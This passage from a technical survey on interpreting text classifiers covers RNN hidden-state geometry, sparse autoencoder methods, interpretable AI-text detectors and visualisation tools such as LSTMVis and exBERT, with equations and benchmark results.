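They also found that the GRU gives extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. The first words count more because the GRU's initial state is off the line, in the same region as after an intensifier. The last words count more because part of each word's effect on the score normally fades over about 50 words, and the review ends before this happens. A similar effect might help explain why a single "Wonderful" at the end of short reviews did so much damage in Donnelly and Roegiest's test, though that was a different network. In the GRU, both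 effects are small. Removing the emphasis at the start changed test accuracy by 0.17 points, and removing it at the end changed accuracy by 0.05 points.

The researchers added these mechanisms to a bag-of-words model to see how much of the GRU's advantage they explain. The new model had 400 modifier words whose influence faded over the following words, and it gave extra weight to the beginning and end of the text. On Yelp it reached 95.6%, compared with 93.6% for the plain bag of words and 95.8% for the GRU, so it closed about 90% of the gap between them. On IMDB it did better than the GRU but recovered only 60% of the LSTM's lead over the bag of words, so the LSTM must have learned something there that the new model leaves out.

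### More than two classes

With N classes, the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so a network that adds up evidence needs to track N − 1 numbers. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that the hidden states usually fill a shape with that many dimensions. For three news topics, the shape is roughly an equilateral triangle with one topic at each corner. "Football" pushes the state towards the sports corner, and most words hardly move it. For four topics, it is a tetrahedron. With artificial data, the pattern held for up to ten classes.

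Other kinds of labels produced different shapes:

| Task | Shape | What the network keeps track of |
|---|---|---|
| N unrelated classes, one label per text | Simplex (line, triangle, tetrahedron and so on) with N − 1 dimensions | Relative evidence for each class |
| Three or five star ratings | Plane | Roughly, how positive and how strong the opinion is |
| N labels that can occur together | Cube-like shape with N dimensions | Evidence for and against each label |

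In the plane for star ratings, repeating "poor" never has the same effect as "horrible", as it eventually would if the network used a single sentiment score. The word "okay" also counts as evidence for three stars instead of having no effect.

Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from how many times each word occurs in each class, but the shape also depends on training. When they penalised large weights more heavily, the tetrahedron for four news topics collapsed into a square. In all 30 training runs, "sports" ended up opposite either "business" or "science and technology", the two topics whose typical words were the strongest evidence against sports. The heavier penalty also removed the effects of word order before the shape collapsed. With three emotion labels, the states lay mostly in a plane instead of a cube, probably because few texts had more than one label.

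### Intent detection

Intent detection, which sorts requests to a voice assistant by what the user wants, fits this pattern less well. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a dataset with seven equally common intents. They found three to five separate stable points, with *saddle points* between them, rather than a continuous surface of fixed points. A saddle point attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others, so similar states can move towards different stable points.

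The states also needed fewer than the expected six dimensions. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues (2026) report that four dimensions contained 95% of the variance in a GRU with 20 units, and five in an LSTM of the same size. This is consistent with the argument about N − 1 numbers, because even two dimensions can separate seven classes if their weight vectors point in different directions, as long as the network does not need to store every possible balance of evidence. Requests like "Play twenties on Groove Shark" are short, so there may be little evidence to balance.

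The 2026 paper also uses the geometry to diagnose errors. The researchers trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries of which 74% are about flights. Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but the network failed on many rare intents. For each intent, they measured separation and alignment. *Separation* compares how far a text's final state is from others of the same intent with how far it is from the nearest other intent, on a scale from −1 to 1. *Alignment* is the cosine similarity between the centre of an intent's final states and that intent's row of weights in the final layer.

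| Intent | Training texts | Test texts | F1 | Separation | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |
| Quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The network grouped the hidden states for flight-number enquiries well, but the final layer's weights did not point toward that group. Retraining only the final layer might fix this. The hidden states for meal enquiries were mixed with those of other intents, so the recurrent part would probably need more examples.

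These diagnoses are tentative, because some intents have only a handful of test texts. Alignment also leaves out the length of the weight vectors and the constants in the final layer, both of which affect the label. "Quantity" scores well on both measures but has a low F1, because the network labelled all three quantity enquiries correctly but gave the same label to about five other texts. *Bias in Intent Detection* (2025), by the same researchers, proposes similar measures for detecting bias.

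### Using the geometry for debugging

For a sentiment classifier, the most useful result of this analysis is the number **ℓ**ᵀK**x** for each word in the vocabulary. Ranking the words by this number replaces dozens of word clouds with a single list, and the modifier analysis adds the words that change the effect of others. In a classifier that separates surgeons from nurses, the ranking could reveal that "she" moves the state towards "nurse". The eigenvalues would show whether this effect lasts until the end of the biography.

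Removing the effect of "she" is harder, because "she" and legitimate words like "midwife" move the state along the same line. Disabling that direction would remove the evidence from both. There is also no particular unit to disable. The modifier experiment successfully disabled a set of directions, but this made the GRU ignore negation and emphasis in general. Removing only the effect of "she" would require changing its embedding or retraining the network.

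The method also depends on the classifier's design. All the networks above process the text in one direction and use the final state to choose a label. The LSTMs in FIND are bidirectional and use max pooling, so the state's position on a line at any one moment would not determine their score.

### Are single units meaningless?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted every unit of an LSTM over the first 150 words of two reviews and described the curves as inscrutable at a glance. It is tempting to conclude that the line has a meaning and the units do not. However, the two descriptions are compatible. If the state lies on a straight line, the value of unit i is

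$$s_i = a_i + \theta\, m_i$$

where θ is the position along the line, **m** is the line's direction and aᵢ is a constant. Every unit for which mᵢ is not zero therefore tracks the sentiment. Its curve looks messy because the actual state also includes short-lived effects, such as those of modifiers, which this equation leaves out.

The number of dimensions does not determine how many units are involved. With four units, the line could have the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), with all the evidence in one unit, or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with the evidence spread equally across all four. Both are one-dimensional, so the usual measures of dimension cannot distinguish them.

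Real networks can combine the two patterns. The sentiment neuron predicted sentiment well by itself, although the other units in its network held nearly the same information.

A simple calculation could help someone decide whether to examine single units. Aitken and colleagues use a formula called the participation ratio to count important dimensions. Applied to the entries of **m**, it estimates how many units the line involves:

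$$\frac{\left(\sum_i m_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i m_i^4}$$

The result is 1 for the first direction above and 4 for the second. It is worth describing the few units with the largest entries if the result is small, but if it is in the hundreds, descriptions of single units will mostly repeat each other.

Unit descriptions also apply only to the network they came from. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. A retrained classifier would need new unit descriptions but would probably still have the line.

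## Splitting activations into sparse features

Single units often respond to several patterns, as one dense neuron did in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that turns the units' activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

### Superposition

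*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) attributes polysemantic units to *superposition*, the usual explanation, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. Each concept has its own direction in the activation space, and the directions overlap.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer represents three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\mathbf{a} = (1,\,0), \qquad \mathbf{b} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad \mathbf{c} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

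The first unit rises when **a** is present and falls when **b** or **c** is, so no single concept describes it. The concepts are still recoverable. If **a** is present with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0), and their inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths of **a**, **b** and **c**.

The trick fails when concepts occur together. If **a** and **b** are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each concept appears at half its strength. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so a larger layer can hold thousands of directions with little interference, as long as few of them are active at a time.

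### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for such directions without knowing the concepts in advance. Its encoder turns a vector of activations **h** into a longer vector **z**, and its decoder tries to rebuild **h** from **z**:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j$$

Each entry zⱼ is the activation of one sparse feature, whose direction **d**ⱼ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix. TopK again keeps only the k largest entries. Training minimises the squared error ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², usually with an extra term that revives *dead features*, which never activate.

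Earlier SAEs used ReLU instead of TopK and added a penalty to the loss:

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero, but it also shrinks the rest, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 should have the value 3, the loss for giving it the value z is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature's value is 2.5 instead of 3.

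The top-k rule avoids this shrinkage but gives a simple token as many features as a complicated one. Its results can also depend heavily on k. In one experiment covered by the survey, which used artificial data built from 128 known features, a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

An SAE for BERT's 768-entry vectors might have 6,144 sparse features. For each token, the encoder computes one weighted sum per feature and keeps the eight largest as the active features, and the decoder adds up the directions of those eight. The encoder and decoder matrices have 4.7 million weights each, so the SAE is less than a tenth the size of BERT. On average, a feature is active on one token in 768, which gives about 1,300 examples per million tokens. A review of 150 tokens produces at most 1,200 feature activations.

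Eight directions rarely add up to exactly **h**, and the missing part may affect the classifier's label. If someone replaces **h** with **ĥ** and disables a feature at the same time, the two effects get mixed up. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the missing part. For a single feature, it amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

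Bağcı and colleagues avoid the error by splitting a unit's incoming weights into parts that sum exactly to the original weights, but they developed this method for vision models.

### Choosing the layer, texts and dictionary size

An SAE describes only the layer it was trained on. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an SAE for text classifiers and trained one at every layer of two classifiers. At earlier layers, the rebuilt activations preserved fewer of the classifier's labels, and the texts that activated the same feature were generally less alike. The final vector at the classification token is therefore the natural starting point for a BERT classifier.

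Training on this token alone gives one vector per text. Training on every token gives far more data and shows where in the text each feature is active. The 120,000 articles of the AG News dataset, with about 38 words each, provide more than 4 million vectors instead of 120,000. To classify a whole text, one must then combine the feature activations from its tokens. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) takes each feature's maximum over the whole text, as a convolutional classifier does.

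A larger dictionary (the list of sparse features) can separate finer patterns, but it also gives us more features to describe and may split one concept among several of them. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn of *absorption*, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have one feature for "she" and another for "she" in medical biographies, and only the medical feature might activate on a nurse's biography. The general feature would then be zero even though the biography contains "she", and disabling it would not remove the bias there.

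Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on general text are available for several open language models, but fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so one of these SAEs may fit a fine-tuned classifier poorly. Le Bail and colleagues instead train an SAE from scratch on the classifier's own data and estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 texts are enough. With so little data, training repeats each text many times (about 83 times for AG News), and some features end up active on a large share of the texts.

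### ClassifSAE

ClassifSAE, a method from Le Bail and colleagues, extends a top-k SAE with a small classifier and a penalty on features that activate too often.

The small classifier is a single linear layer that receives only a chosen subset of the sparse features. It learns to reproduce the original classifier's predictions, including the wrong ones, while the SAE learns to rebuild the activations. This training pushes the features that matter for the label into the subset, while the others help rebuild the activations. Someone who only wants to understand the labels can ignore the features outside the subset.

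The penalty sets a target for how often a feature may activate, which was 10% in the experiments. In a batch of 500 texts, each feature can be active on 50 without any cost. If it is active on 200, the 150 weakest activations are added to the loss. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

where the terms stand for the reconstruction error, the small classifier's error and the penalty.

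Le Bail and colleagues use three measures:

- *Completeness* is the share of texts that keep their label when the rebuilt activations replace the original ones.
- *Causal effect* is the share of labels that change when one concept is disabled, counting only the texts on which the concept is active. A concept that is active on 2% of texts and decides half of their labels scores 50%. Averaged over all texts, it would score only 1%.
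- *Coherence* is the average similarity between the texts that activate a concept, according to a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. On the standardised scale, 0 is the average similarity of two texts from the dataset, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

The comparison covered seven classifiers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and four datasets: AG News, IMDB film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Each method had to find 20 concepts. The main competitors were ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that preserve the predictions, and HI-Concept, which adds a reward for concepts that change the predictions when disabled. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

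| Classifier | Causal effect (%), HI-Concept | Causal effect (%), ClassifSAE | Coherence, HI-Concept | Coherence, ConceptSHAP | Coherence, ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.7 | 9.9 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Pythia 410M | 16.8 | 14.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 1B | 16.8 | 14.9 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.2 | 12.0 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
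| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 11.3 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 17.6 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

HI-Concept has the larger causal effect on six of the seven classifiers, as expected, since its training rewards something very close to this measure. ClassifSAE has the more coherent concepts on six. The exception in both cases is Llama, where ClassifSAE has the larger causal effect and ConceptSHAP's concepts are slightly more coherent. Completeness is high for both main methods, at 96 to 98% for ClassifSAE and 98 to nearly 100% for HI-Concept.

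The results differ greatly between datasets. On offensive tweets, ClassifSAE had the larger causal effect on five of the seven classifiers. On IMDB, its advantage in coherence almost disappeared, perhaps because a 234-word film review covers too many things for one concept to make two reviews similar. All the results come from a single random seed.

Concepts with a large causal effect are not always useful for debugging a classifier. HI-Concept's concepts were active on 39 to 62% of the texts, compared with 8 to 10% for ClassifSAE. Disabling a concept that simply meant "sports" would change many labels but reveal little about why the classifier chose them. Coherence also has a weakness because it rewards concepts whose texts share a topic. A feature that responded to "she" in every kind of text would score poorly, even though it would be easy to describe and important to find.

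Le Bail and colleagues also tested the two additions separately on Pythia 1B. The small classifier mainly increased the causal effect, and the penalty mainly improved coherence.

ClassifSAE also trains faster than the competing methods because it needs only the stored activations and labels, while they have to run the rest of the language model repeatedly. The times below are for AG News on one A100 GPU.

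| Method | BERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ClassifSAE | 2 min 34 s | 14 min 8 s |
| ConceptSHAP | 9 min 10 s | 45 min 38 s |
| HI-Concept | 10 min 56 s | 1 h 23 min 47 s |

One of their examples shows how the concepts can help with debugging. Pythia 1B labelled an article about Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news instead of sport. Two of the three active concepts were linked to sport. The third was linked to world news, and an attribution method traced it to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the agency's name with world news, an accidental pattern that someone might want to remove.

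### ClasSAE

The similarly named ClasSAE, which Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) introduced in October 2026 in *ClasSAE*, links every sparse feature to classes during training. It learns a table M with a row for each feature and a column for each class. An entry near 1 means that the feature belongs to the class, and a fixed total budget prevents every feature from belonging to every class. For each training example, the method computes the share of active features that belong to the example's class:

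$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ \text{active}} M_{ic}$$

If eight features are active and six of them belong to the class, the score is 0.75. Training changes both the table and the encoder to raise the correct class's score relative to the others. It uses a smooth version of the top-k rule so that the choice of active features can also improve. After training, the table lists the classes each feature belongs to, and the class with the highest score serves as a prediction.

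Stępień and colleagues tested ClasSAE only on images. They used 768-entry vectors from the image model CLIP, a dictionary of 16,384 features with about 380 active, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table agreed well with one computed from new images, with average cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.85 for the three versions of the method, compared with 0.56 for the best ordinary SAE. Shuffling the class labels before training lowered the similarity to 0.02, so the agreement came from real class structure. The three versions classified 75.0 to 79.9% of images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the best ordinary SAE.

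These gains came with some loss of accuracy in rebuilding the activations. ClasSAE explained 86 to 93% of their variance, compared with 97% for a standard SAE that shares a budget of active features across each batch. Training ClasSAE took about an hour, compared with under ten minutes for the standard SAE.

ClasSAE spreads each class over many features, which is a drawback for debugging. Stępień and colleagues removed the features most closely linked to a class and measured how much this hurt a classifier for that class without affecting others. With 600 features removed, too many for a person to realistically inspect first, ClasSAE scored 0.47 to 0.52 and the best ordinary SAE scored 0.43. With only 20 removed, which a person could inspect, ClasSAE scored at most 0.08, while several ordinary SAEs scored above 0.42.

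ClasSAE would also need changes for most text classifiers. Its experiments allowed an average of 40 classes per feature, which is impossible for a classifier with four news topics. ClasSAE learns from the correct labels, whereas ClassifSAE learns from the classifier's own predictions, so ClasSAE's features may reflect how the classes differ in the data rather than how a particular classifier distinguishes them.

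### Detectors of AI-written text

Dugan and colleagues, also in October 2026, used sparse features to build the classifier itself. They wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a teacher or an editor could question. They took sparse features from four layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, computed each feature's maximum activation over the text, and kept only features whose automatically written descriptions predicted their activations well. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to these features. Each feature the regression kept has a description and a weight, so a user can see which features contributed most to a decision.

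They compared three sets of sparse features. The first came from the original Gemma, using a ready-made SAE trained on general text. The second also came from the original Gemma, but with the SAE trained further on the detection texts. The third came from a Gemma that they had first fine-tuned as a detector. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on texts similar to the training texts and on three less familiar collections.

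| Detector | Familiar texts | COLING, development test | COLING, final test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Hand-designed linguistic features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Original Gemma, general SAE | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Original Gemma, SAE adapted to the task | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, SAE adapted to the task | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

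The sparse version of the fine-tuned detector roughly matches the original, including its poor results on unfamiliar COLING texts. However, it catches fewer AI texts when the false positive rate must be low. With 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, it caught 64.5% of the AI texts in RAID, while the original caught 74.9%.

The features of the original Gemma did much better on unfamiliar COLING texts. This may be because of the SAE, or because fine-tuning made the detector rely on peculiarities of its training texts. A linear classifier trained directly on the original Gemma's activations would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Training the SAE further on the task's own texts raised the F1 score on the final COLING test from 80.9 to 92.2. With the general SAE, the strongest features mostly concerned topics and sources, such as HTML code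 and software licences.

In a separate experiment on academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, and the sparse features suggest that formatting was the reason. One feature responded to double colons after bold headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. Another responded to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop, which occurred in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. A detector that relies on such formatting could fail as soon as someone changes the prompt. Dugan and colleagues note that formatting can be legitimate evidence if AI systems use it consistently, and they let whoever runs the detector decide whether to rely on it.

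To test whether the features affect decisions as their weights suggest, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. The change in the detector's score correlated with the feature's importance at about 0.8 on peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 on general texts. The feature lists also help people evade detection. A plain request to make a text sound more human changed the verdict in at most 8.7% of cases, but three rounds of rewriting guided by the active features changed it in 60 to 100%.

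### Simpler alternatives

Sparse features may not improve accuracy over the simplest alternative, a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Dugan and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons as finding that classifiers on sparse features do about as well as linear probes but no better. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between studies to weak baselines. Some studies that favoured sparse features compared them only with the activations at the last token. In a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the apparent advantage of sparse features collected from the whole text shrank when the probe also used the whole text.

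Simple directions can also be better for changing a model's behaviour. The survey cites a test of methods for controlling which language a model writes in. Adding the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text scored 84.5, and the same procedure with sparse features scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the sparse features may not explain the whole gap.

Defenders usually reply that sparse features are for discovery. Someone who suspects that a classifier uses gender can label texts and train a probe for gender, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe whenever the target is known. But a probe cannot reveal a pattern that nobody thought to label, and few people would have trained one for double colons or the name of a news agency.

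For discovery, though, SAEs also have to be compared with the model's own neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports standard tests on both kinds of features in several language models. The description score below measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description.

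| Features | Description score, Gemma 2 2B | Description score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Sparse features | 0.782 | 0.817 |

Most of the difference disappears when only the ten most active neurons count, so much of the SAE's advantage on this test may come from ignoring weak activations. One of the researchers read the top texts for 50 neurons and 50 sparse features without knowing which kind each text came from, and could make sense of 14 neurons and 15 sparse features. Neurons were less prone to absorption than sparse features.

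Sparse features did better than neurons in a test close to debugging, which measures how well one can remove a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession. They scored 0.170 on Gemma and 0.219 on Llama, compared with 0.041 and 0.048 for neurons. These scores are low on a scale up to 1, and Ye and colleagues found them highly unstable.

Their study supports interpreting the neurons inside a transformer's layers before training an SAE. It does not show that the 768 entries of BERT's final vector are as easy to interpret, since each entry mixes contributions from many neurons. An SAE may still be useful for describing the vector that the final layer receives.

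### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

The training of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce a different dictionary of features. Stępień and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data learned substantially different features. This undermines the idea that the sparse features are the model's true components, because different SAEs would give different lists of those components.

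A dictionary can still be useful without being unique. If disabling a feature changes the labels of articles that mention AFP, the classifier does respond to AFP, even if another SAE would divide that response among three features. One should save the SAE together with the descriptions of its features, since the descriptions are useless for any other dictionary. Before changing a classifier because of a sparse feature, one should also train a second SAE with another seed and check whether it leads to the same conclusion about the classifier, even if no single feature matches.

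### Mamba, RWKV and other recurrent models

SAEs do not require a transformer. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models whose layers output vectors, as a transformer's do, and several research groups have trained ordinary SAEs on these outputs. The memory that such models carry from word to word is harder to handle because, in recent versions, it is a matrix.

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, developed an SAE for this memory. The main experiments used a layer type called Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory S at each token as follows:

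$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}\right)S_{t-1} + \beta_t\mathbf{k}_t\mathbf{v}_t^{\top}$$

The number αₜ acts like an LSTM's forget gate, and the last term is the new content. The product of the column **k**ₜ and the row **v**ₜ is a 128 × 128 matrix whose 16,384 entries are determined by only 256 numbers. An ordinary SAE would treat the memory as one long vector, and its directions would generally not be products of a column and a row. WriteSAE makes every direction such a product, so a sparse feature can replace what the model writes at one token.

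Young tested this by replacing the model's new content with the most active feature and comparing the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, the replacement changed these probabilities less than deleting the content did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The same was true at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2, whose memory needs features of a different form.

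The method did not work on every model. The feature beat deletion in only 45.3% of cases on RWKV-7, which is no better than chance, and in 48% on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The larger model's SAE rebuilt the memory more accurately, so a low reconstruction error does not guarantee that single features can replace what the model writes. The special form was not always necessary, since an ordinary SAE did just as well in the smaller Qwen model once Young had reduced its directions to the same form. Only 316 of the 2,048 features in the smaller model were ever active on the validation texts, and fewer than 1% reappeared with another random seed.

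Young tested language models but no text classifiers. The matrix form is unnecessary for an LSTM or GRU classifier, because its memory is already a vector. One could train an ordinary SAE on the hidden states at every word and take each sparse feature's maximum over the text, as Dugan and colleagues do. This would give a list of positions for each feature, but one would still have to read the words before each one. Disabling a feature at one word would also change all the later states, unless one disabled it only after the network had processed the whole text.

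## Interactive tools for LSTM and transformer classifiers

Word clouds, top passages and sparse features soon produce more material than anyone can read in full. An interactive tool lets a user start from an error or a suspicious word and look up only what is relevant to it. The tools provide different information, and the differences are easiest to see on a single misclassified text.

*Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (Garcia, Munz and Weiskopf, 2021) describes an LSTM that labelled a negative IMDB film review as positive. The first half of the review is mostly negative. The second half names an actor, then turns to a better film, and ends with the words "academy award winner".

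### Finding where the prediction changed

The tool by Garcia and colleagues shows at which word a prediction changed. It needs the hidden states that a trained LSTM produces on a set of texts. For each word, it computes the *expected prediction*, which is the output the classifier would give if the text ended there. With two classes, this is

$$p_t = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{y}_t + b)$$

where **y**ₜ is the LSTM's output after word t, and **w** and b are the final layer's weights and constant. The tool colours each word from pink (negative) through grey to blue (positive). The misclassified review starts out pink and turns blue only in the second half. After the last three words, nothing follows that could bring the prediction back down.

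The tool also plots the path of the hidden state in two dimensions, among the states from other reviews. It uses t-SNE, a projection method that keeps similar states together but distorts longer distances. In the paper's main example, one step looks long on the plot but is shorter than another step in the same review. A bar chart therefore shows the true distance for every word.

In that example, the expected prediction jumped to strongly positive at the name of the actress Kristy Swanson, although nothing earlier in the sentence was positive. Garcia and colleagues call this an undesired bias, but they did not check by replacing the name with another. That check would have been worthwhile because a jump does not always come from the word just read. For example, the sentiment neuron made one of its larger changes at "in the film".

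The method suits classifiers that use the last hidden state, such as the 100-unit LSTM in this example. A bidirectional LSTM with max pooling would need a separate run on every shortened text, because its backward LSTM starts from the end of the text.

*Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings* (Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich, 2019) applies a similar idea to the inside of the LSTM. The network had two layers of 300 units and predicted the next word. For each of 17 vectors (the word embedding and eight vectors per layer, including the gates), a separate linear classifier was trained to predict the same thing as the network. The tool shows each vector as a small bar chart of its classifier's predictions. In one sentence, the chart for the old memory still showed a noun coming next, while the chart for the new content showed a verb, and the network predicted a verb. In a review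 classifier, the charts would show labels instead of words, and could show whether "positive" came from the latest words or from the memory.

A chart with no clear top prediction is hard to interpret. The classifier trained on the top layer's output had a perplexity of 70, close to the network's own 66.5, but the one trained on the top layer's cell state had a perplexity several orders of magnitude higher. Sawatzky and colleagues explain that the cell state holds information for later words as well as the next one. The linear classifier may also be unable to read information that is there, because the network applies tanh and the output gate to the cell state before using it.

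### Finding the units active on a phrase

Once the user knows that the last three words matter, they can look for the units involved. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built a tool for this. It takes the activations of all units after every word, and it works with any recurrent network that can export them. The user marks a phrase from word a to word b and sets a threshold ℓ. The tool then selects the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase:

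$$S_1 = \{\, i : y_{t,i} \ge \ell \;\text{ for all }\; a \le t \le b \,\}$$

The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are active all the time.

LSTMVis next searches the dataset for passages that activate the same units and lists the 50 best matches. Suppose "academy award winner" selects units 4, 17 and 52. A passage that activates all three ranks above one that activates only 4 and 17. Between two passages that activate all three, the one with fewer other active units ranks higher. If the matches are all about prizes, the units probably detect a narrow pattern. If they contain many kinds of praise, the units more likely track positive sentiment in general, and the error has less to do with awards than with the classifier counting praise for another film as praise for the one under review.

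Because only high values count as active, a unit that responds to the phrase with −0.9 would not appear in the results. Users can get around this by exporting a second copy of the activations with the signs reversed.

Strobelt and colleagues tried the tool on an LSTM with two layers of 650 units that predicted the next word in *Wall Street Journal* articles. When they selected a noun phrase, nearly all the matches were also noun phrases. They then checked this outside the tool by computing the set of active units for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated part of the data, and the two kinds separated clearly. Single units rarely had a clear meaning in text, apart from a few that responded to quotation marks, brackets or commas. This agrees with Karpathy's low estimate and is a good reason to search for groups of units.

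The tool plots each unit as a line, and the full plot becomes hard to read with more than 500 units. Strobelt and colleagues tested automatic ways to reduce the number of lines but rejected them because the results were harder to interpret.

### Grouping units and words together

RNNVis, the tool for which Ming and colleagues developed the expected response, describes units through words rather than through passages, as LSTMVis does. It groups the units and the words at the same time and shows each group of units next to a cloud of the words that affect it most. The interface can show 2,000 units in up to 20 groups. Clicking a word, such as "award", colours every unit by its expected response to that word. A separate view shows how much each group changes at each word of a sentence.

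This sentence view restores some of the context that the averages remove. Ming and colleagues compared "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same two clauses in reverse order. The units linked to negative words changed much more at "though" in the first sentence than in the second. The network had not yet processed the clause after "though", so it was evidently responding to the praise that came before.

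The most useful case study for debugging involved a 50-unit GRU trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. With two groups, RNNVis separated mostly positive words from mostly negative ones, but strong negative words like "bad" and "worst" were missing from the word clouds, although they occurred in the data. This made the expert using the tool suspicious, and the data turned out to contain about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the data was balanced by oversampling and the model was retrained, "worst", "bad" and "rude" appeared in the negative cloud, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

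The clouds gave someone a reason to count the labels, which would have revealed the imbalance in seconds. The gain in accuracy is less certain than it looks because Ming and colleagues do not say whether they balanced the data before or after setting aside the test reviews. If they balanced it before, copies of the same review could be in both the training and test sets.

Each link between a group of units and a group of words averages the responses of all those units to all those words, so opposite responses can also cancel out. The words may therefore affect the units even when no link appears.

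### Attention viewers and exBERT

A BERT classifier could make the same mistake on the film review, but it has no hidden state that it updates word by word. Many tools for transformers display attention instead. BertViz draws lines from each token to the tokens that a head attends to, and Attention Flows compares heads before and after fine-tuning.

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) combines such a display with a search. The user supplies a sentence, a transformer and a grammatically annotated reference corpus. After the user selects a token and a layer, the tool finds the 50 corpus tokens with the most similar vectors and charts their annotations. It can also search by the output of one or more attention heads.

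In their case study, Hoover and colleagues masked the word "escape" in a sentence and followed BERT's vector for it through the 12 layers. In an early layer, the most similar tokens were mostly punctuation and words like "the". By the middle of the network, they were mostly verbs. One head attended to the following word in all 50 matches. No single head in the layer they examined detected direct objects, but two heads together did, so interpreting heads separately can be as misleading as interpreting single units.

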